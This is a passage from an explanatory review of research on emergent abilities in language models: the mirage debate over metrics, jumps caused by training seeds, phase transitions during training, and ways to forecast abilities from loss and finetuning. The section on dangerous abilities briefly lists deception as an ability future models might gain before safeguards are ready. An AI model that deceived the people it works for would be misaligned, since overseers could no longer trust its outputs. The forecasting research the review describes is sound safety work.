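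They then generated more test questions. Every model now scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match, and scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is good evidence that the small models had some ability that earlier tests had missed. The evidence that this ability grew smoothly with model size is weaker, because the four sizes tested are far apart and a bend in the curve between them could go undetected.

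Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, replies in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is what people want from arithmetic. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no help even though it is close. This is a fair defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness. A program that fails at its last step may be useless, and a user may well experience the final improvement as sudden. But by replying this way, Wei concedes Schaeffer and colleagues' main point, which is about whether the model itself changed suddenly.

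Wei also answers the complaint that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. He redrew one of the arithmetic graphs on a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible.

### Multiple-choice tests and BIG-Bench

Wei and colleagues had themselves raised the problem with exact match in 2022. They argued that it was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks such as Word in Context, where the model picks from a few options instead of writing a long answer.

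Schaeffer and colleagues respond that multiple-choice scoring distorts progress in another way. It gives a point when the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other. Suppose a question has two options, and three successively larger models give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51. Their scores are 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct answer, falls from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24. *Finite Certificates* proves that, in general, a score with a threshold can jump while the underlying quantity changes in arbitrarily small steps.

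The threshold explains a jump on one question more easily than a jump on a benchmark. A benchmark score averages many questions, so if they cross the threshold at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. The average jumps only if many questions cross at about the same size, and the threshold alone doesn't explain why they would.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family a score, which is high when the total change across model sizes is large compared with the typical change from one size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases of emergence in a separate list that Wei had labelled by hand.

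These figures fit the mirage explanation, but the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, since a metric used on more tasks will tend to show more jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps may be flukes, because researchers could search through about a million combinations of task, metric and model family. Their own figures (220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families) give about 88,000 combinations, which is still enough for some jumps to appear by chance.

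"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the effect of the scoring threshold directly, using outputs from Google's LaMDA models. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jump disappeared when the same outputs were rescored with the Brier score.

However, a continuous metric can show that an ability grew smoothly only if it tracks that ability. Wei and colleagues looked at three multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy jumped. The loss on the correct answer fell steadily even while accuracy was near chance. But the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together in the smaller models, and separated only at the size where accuracy rose. The smaller models were getting better at predicting the text of the answers without getting much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

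Their evidence on written answers is also mixed. On three such tasks, loss improved before the usual score jumped, but its curve bent at the jump, forming what they call an "elbow". Wei's blog post describes this bend as large and hard to predict for one of the tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Jumps also remained under metrics that give partial credit by comparing an answer's words with a reference answer. But Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations suggest that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can themselves produce jumps, so those jumps are weaker evidence than the bend in the loss.

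### Making jumps on purpose

If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to create one where nobody had reported any. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) explains that nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, and that vision researchers did not use such harsh metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the images whose error was below a cutoff, for some cutoffs the count rose sharply at a certain network size. They produced similar jumps in networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

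These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but they do not show that it caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, praised the work in Quanta Magazine but added, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage."

### Jumps that come from the seed

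Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point to variation between training runs, which both sides had mostly left out. A typical scaling graph has one run per model size, but runs of the same size can turn out very differently.

Researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, using different random seeds. At many sizes, some networks did well and others failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of networks that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

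Suppose every training run scores either 0% or 90%, and the chance of scoring 90% at five successive model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly from 9% to 81%. But someone who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 0% and 90%, and may conclude that the ability appears at the size where a run first happened to succeed.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, so exact match did not cause them. This loss is a continuous counterpart to exact match because a single wrong token makes an answer fail. A continuous metric therefore doesn't always reveal a smooth change within a single series of models, even when the chance of success changes smoothly.

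They found something similar in language models with 0.5 billion parameters from the Qwen family. Training many of these from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times and continued training each copy. They tested the copies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, some copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. The losses also formed clusters. With 1.5 billion parameters and the same data, every copy scored around or above the guessing level. The addition experiment is cleaner evidence, because much of the split on MMLU comes from the answer format rather than knowledge, and resetting two parts of a trained model only approximates independent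 training runs.

One change with size was abrupt even across many seeds. Networks with a single layer, however wide, never learned to add longer numbers than they had trained on, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers. Zhao and colleagues take this threshold to be the minimum capacity for the task. The typical run succeeded only at a larger size, so a graph with one run per size can badly overestimate how large a model needs to be.

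### Jumps during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues looked for the internal change behind a jump. They studied five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training.

In one task, the model sees a sequence, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, a continuous measure. This probability stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. At the two largest sizes, all ten models learned the task, while at smaller sizes some never did.

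The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Before the leap, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy. The researchers took the checkpoint from just before the leap and forced up to 16 of its heads to use the attention patterns from just after it. This change alone produced most of the improvement in performance.

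That experiment is stronger evidence than a graph because it identifies a part of the model that changed and shows that the change affects performance. It also suggests that the model already had everything else it needed and lacked only the right attention patterns. But the models were small and the tasks simple. The checkpoints around most jumps were 1,000 training steps apart, so a steep but continuous rise would look the same as a jump. A jump during training also differs from a jump between model sizes, though the first can produce the second. If larger models learn a skill earlier in training, a small model may finish training just before its jump, while a larger one has already made it.

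Other researchers also report sharp changes under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several statistics of the text small models produced, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

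*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several ways to check a particular claim: using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt, removing the worked examples, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. The prompt can greatly affect the score. The largest GPT-3 got 34% of three-digit additions right with no worked examples, 66% with one and 80% with fifty. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest also training several models at each size, though few laboratories could afford this for their largest models.

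### What a smooth or sharp curve implies

If an ability improves smoothly under a metric that tracks it well, the model did not change suddenly. Whether small models lack the ability depends on what counts as having it. A model that gets two digits out of three right has part of the ability to add, but it can't reliably add. Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring does not settle the separate question of whether anyone could have used the smooth curve to predict the large model's exact-match score.

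The result also matters for weak emergence in Chalmers's sense, which depends on surprise. The mirage argument helps explain why the jump surprised people who had seen only exact-match scores. It might not have surprised someone who had been following edit distance.

A smooth curve doesn't show whether an ability is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because his test concerns how an outcome can be derived, not how quickly it appears. All Life, for example, fills the whole grid in a single step and has no weak emergence. In the ordinary Game of Life, the number of live cells averaged over thousands of random grids may change gradually, even if finding out what happens on any one grid requires running it. A smooth curve doesn't affect the case against strong emergence either, since a computer can derive the model's answers whether the curve is smooth or has a jump.

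A jump that still appears with a continuous metric and across many random seeds is good evidence that something inside the model changed, but it doesn't establish weak or strong emergence. Finding the cause, such as a few attention patterns, may even count against weak emergence in Bedau's sense if it lets researchers predict the model's answers without running it in full.

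## Testing whether an ability could have been predicted

People who call an ability unpredictable may mean that nobody predicted it, that no method known at the time would have predicted it, or that no method could have. Researchers can check the first claim against written forecasts. They can test the second by applying methods known at the time to small models only and comparing the forecasts with the scores of larger models.

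Only the claim that no method could have predicted the ability concerns a limit in principle, and no number of failed forecasts can establish it. Taken literally, the claim is false of any language model, because someone with the training data, the update rule and the seed could train the model and test it. A more serious version is that no method that takes less work than training could have predicted the ability, which is close to weak emergence in Bedau's sense.

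The definition by Wei and colleagues rules out only one method, extrapolation from smaller models, so other methods are worth testing.

### Extrapolating scores

The simplest method is to extend the trend in smaller models' scores to larger models. This requires smaller models that already score above chance, because chance-level scores don't show when scores will start to rise.

Even when scores are above chance, the trend is often irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores vary with pretraining loss, the loss on the general text that a model first trains on. The scores closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports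 that accuracy often follows a simple power law under controlled conditions, but that after further training, models with similar compute can differ widely in accuracy.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) attributed part of the difficulty of predicting abilities to the incorrect options in multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer was also first author of the "mirage" paper. The researchers tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and examined how a model's probabilities are turned into a score. The calculation starts with the probability of the correct option among everything the model might write next, divides it by the total probability of the options offered, and awards a point if the correct option has the highest probability.

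For each question in ARC Challenge, a science test, they measured how strongly the result correlated with training compute. At the start of the calculation, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. After the division, only 40% did, and awarding points lowered the correlations further.

Suppose a model gives the correct option, one of four, a probability of 0.4. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 0.6, it answers wrongly. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the wrong options' probabilities, which could vary by orders of magnitude even when the correct option's probability is the same. The Brier score has the same problem, because it also depends on the wrong options. So a continuous metric may show gradual improvement where accuracy shows a jump, and still be hard to extrapolate.

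This explanation covers only multiple-choice tests. The researchers suggested fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question, but they did not show that such trends would extrapolate.

### Using loss instead of size

A small model that trains on enough data can outperform a larger one, so size alone is a poor basis for forecasts. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues used pretraining loss instead. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and used twelve datasets to test copies saved during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of text. When they plotted scores against loss, the scores of models of different sizes largely fell on the same curve.

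Scores rose from the start on eight datasets. On the other four, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

The bend remained when the researchers used continuous metrics. On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score improved before the threshold but stayed no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can improve towards that score by spreading its probability more evenly, without learning which answer is right.

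Suppose a score leaves chance at loss η. With a fixed amount of training data, loss falls with the number of parameters N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability then appears at

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Researchers who know the threshold η can calculate how large a model must be to cross it, but they can learn η only by observing a model that crosses it. They can train a small model for long enough to find the value, then use it for a larger one. The method still cannot predict an ability that no model has yet shown.

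Du and colleagues warned that loss values are not directly comparable between models with different training text or tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that partly eases this limit by showing that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their losses are equal, even if their architectures and tokenizers differ.

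Their own experiments concern the loss curve, which is hard to estimate from small models. They saw no scaling law when they tried four combinations of training settings at each model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another 2025 method, which uses loss on one dataset to predict loss on another for models trained with up to about twenty times the compute. To predict an ability from these losses, a forecaster still has to know which loss corresponds to that ability.

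### Finetuning small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to find the threshold before any model had crossed it. They took small models that still scored at chance and finetuned them, meaning that they trained them further on worked examples of the task. The finetuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, so weaker models could show the ability. More finetuning examples moved the threshold to an even higher loss.

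They treated the score as flat until the loss falls to a threshold E, and as a straight line after that. For D finetuning examples, they fitted

E(D) = k(log D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants. They then extended this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the forecast.

The researchers tested the method on saved copies of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They fitted the curve using only copies with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or close to chance, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

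Snell and colleagues then withheld the more advanced copies to test how early the method could predict an ability. It succeeded with up to 4.3 times less compute than the ability required on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. Forecasts made with even less compute were wrong, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues contrast these results with OpenAI's forecasts for models with a thousand times the compute, which covered tasks where smaller models already beat chance.

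An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in model size. In a further trial on APPS, a difficult programming test, Snell and colleagues forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed at a loss 0.15 nats lower than that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No LLaMA 2 model of that size existed, so they could not check the forecast.

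Snell and colleagues also did not know why finetuning works. It may hasten a change that larger models undergo anyway, or it may bring out an ability that the small model already has. If finetuning brings out existing abilities, a small model's chance-level score on the ordinary test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The method also requires someone to have thought of the ability and collected examples of it, and Snell and colleagues thought it might work less well for AI agents that have to combine many skills.

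### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 short tasks over the course of training. Some tasks were simple, such as putting a word into the plural or into capitals. Others combined simple ones, such as turning "child" into "CHILDREN".

They recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task, then compared the order of the tasks across all 45 pairs of models. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The orders also agreed between model families trained on different data. Models reached the threshold on copying first and on multistep arithmetic much later.

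The agreement depends on the definition of success. When the researchers recorded when a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the correlation dropped to about 0.5. Models usually learned combined tasks after their parts, but in 22 of 76 cases they learned the combined task before at least one of its parts.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks that they had left out of the fit, with an average R² of about 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. They estimated a model's score on a left-out task at a given point in training from its scores on other tasks at the same point, so these were not advance forecasts. Tasks with similar internal representations got the most weight. They built those representations from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the method needs a model that can already do the task.

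R² here is a squared correlation, so it can be high even when a predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. For the largest model, predictions from simple tasks alone had an R² of 0.86 but were off by about 24 percentage points on average.

The stable order could still support forecasts. If one skill has followed another in ten models, it will probably do so in the next one. This doesn't help predict a skill that no model has yet learned.

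*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts when individual training runs will form induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The timing can vary with the seed. Each forecast is based on an earlier change inside the network and gives a range of times. The researchers publicly registered their methods before collecting the data. To count false alarms, they also included training runs that they had altered to block the ability.

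That is a strong test, but researchers already understood induction heads well. For most abilities, nobody yet knows which internal change to look for.

### Scaling laws and Bedau's glider law

An ability can be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense and still be predictable from past experience. In his 1997 paper, Bedau asks whether a Game of Life grid will quickly produce a glider, which he suggests defining as one that appears within a hundred steps and survives for at least twelve. Some cases are easy, since an empty grid never will. In most cases, one has to run the grid and look. But anyone who runs many random grids can count how often gliders appear and state a law:

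prob(X is G) = k

Here X is a random grid, G is the property of quickly producing a glider, and k is the measured frequency. We can use the law to predict roughly how many of the next thousand random grids will produce gliders, but not which ones. Bedau holds that we can generally discover such laws only by observation.

Scaling laws are similar in that researchers found them by training many models and fitting curves to the results. People can use them without tracing how each weight changes. A successful forecast from a scaling law doesn't refute weak emergence, because Bedau's test requires a derivation from the system's own rule and external conditions, not from the results of other training runs.

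Bedau's glider law applies to grids of the same kind as those in the sample, so researchers can use ordinary statistics to estimate how accurate k is likely to be. Scaling laws are most useful for models larger than any in the sample, where forecasters have to assume that the trend continues. The chance that a training run of a given size succeeds is a closer match to Bedau's law, because researchers can measure it by repeating the run with different seeds.

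If someone one day derives a scaling law from the update rule and the statistics of the training text, without running the training, the loss it predicts will not be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Particular abilities still could be, because we cannot tell everything a model can do from its average loss. Forecasts affect weak emergence in Chalmers's sense more directly, because an ability will not surprise people who trust a forecast of it.

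### Warning of dangerous abilities

Developers and governments need time to prepare safeguards. Snell and colleagues list deception, biological risks and malicious software among the abilities that future models might gain. If such an ability appears unexpectedly, a company may not discover it until after training the model, or even after releasing it.

Forecasts like theirs may come too late to help. Snell and colleagues thought high-stakes cases might need forecasts made with a thousandth of the compute that the ability requires, but their own method needed about a quarter of it at best.

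### Loss as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform common safety standards. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

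When models will reach that range depends on how fast loss falls, and the pace has increased. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

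Equal losses would not show that two companies' models are equally capable. The finding that equal loss means equal capability holds only for models with the same training data, and rival companies use different data. Training after pretraining can also give models that used similar compute different abilities.

Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure because it could detect gains from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one measure of progress. He quotes a commentator who is unsure that it is the right measure for controlling the pace of AI but prefers it to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains. Neither measure would identify in advance which dangerous ability a model was about to gain. OpenAI could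 link a loss of 0.76 to mathematical breakthroughs only after a model had reached that loss.
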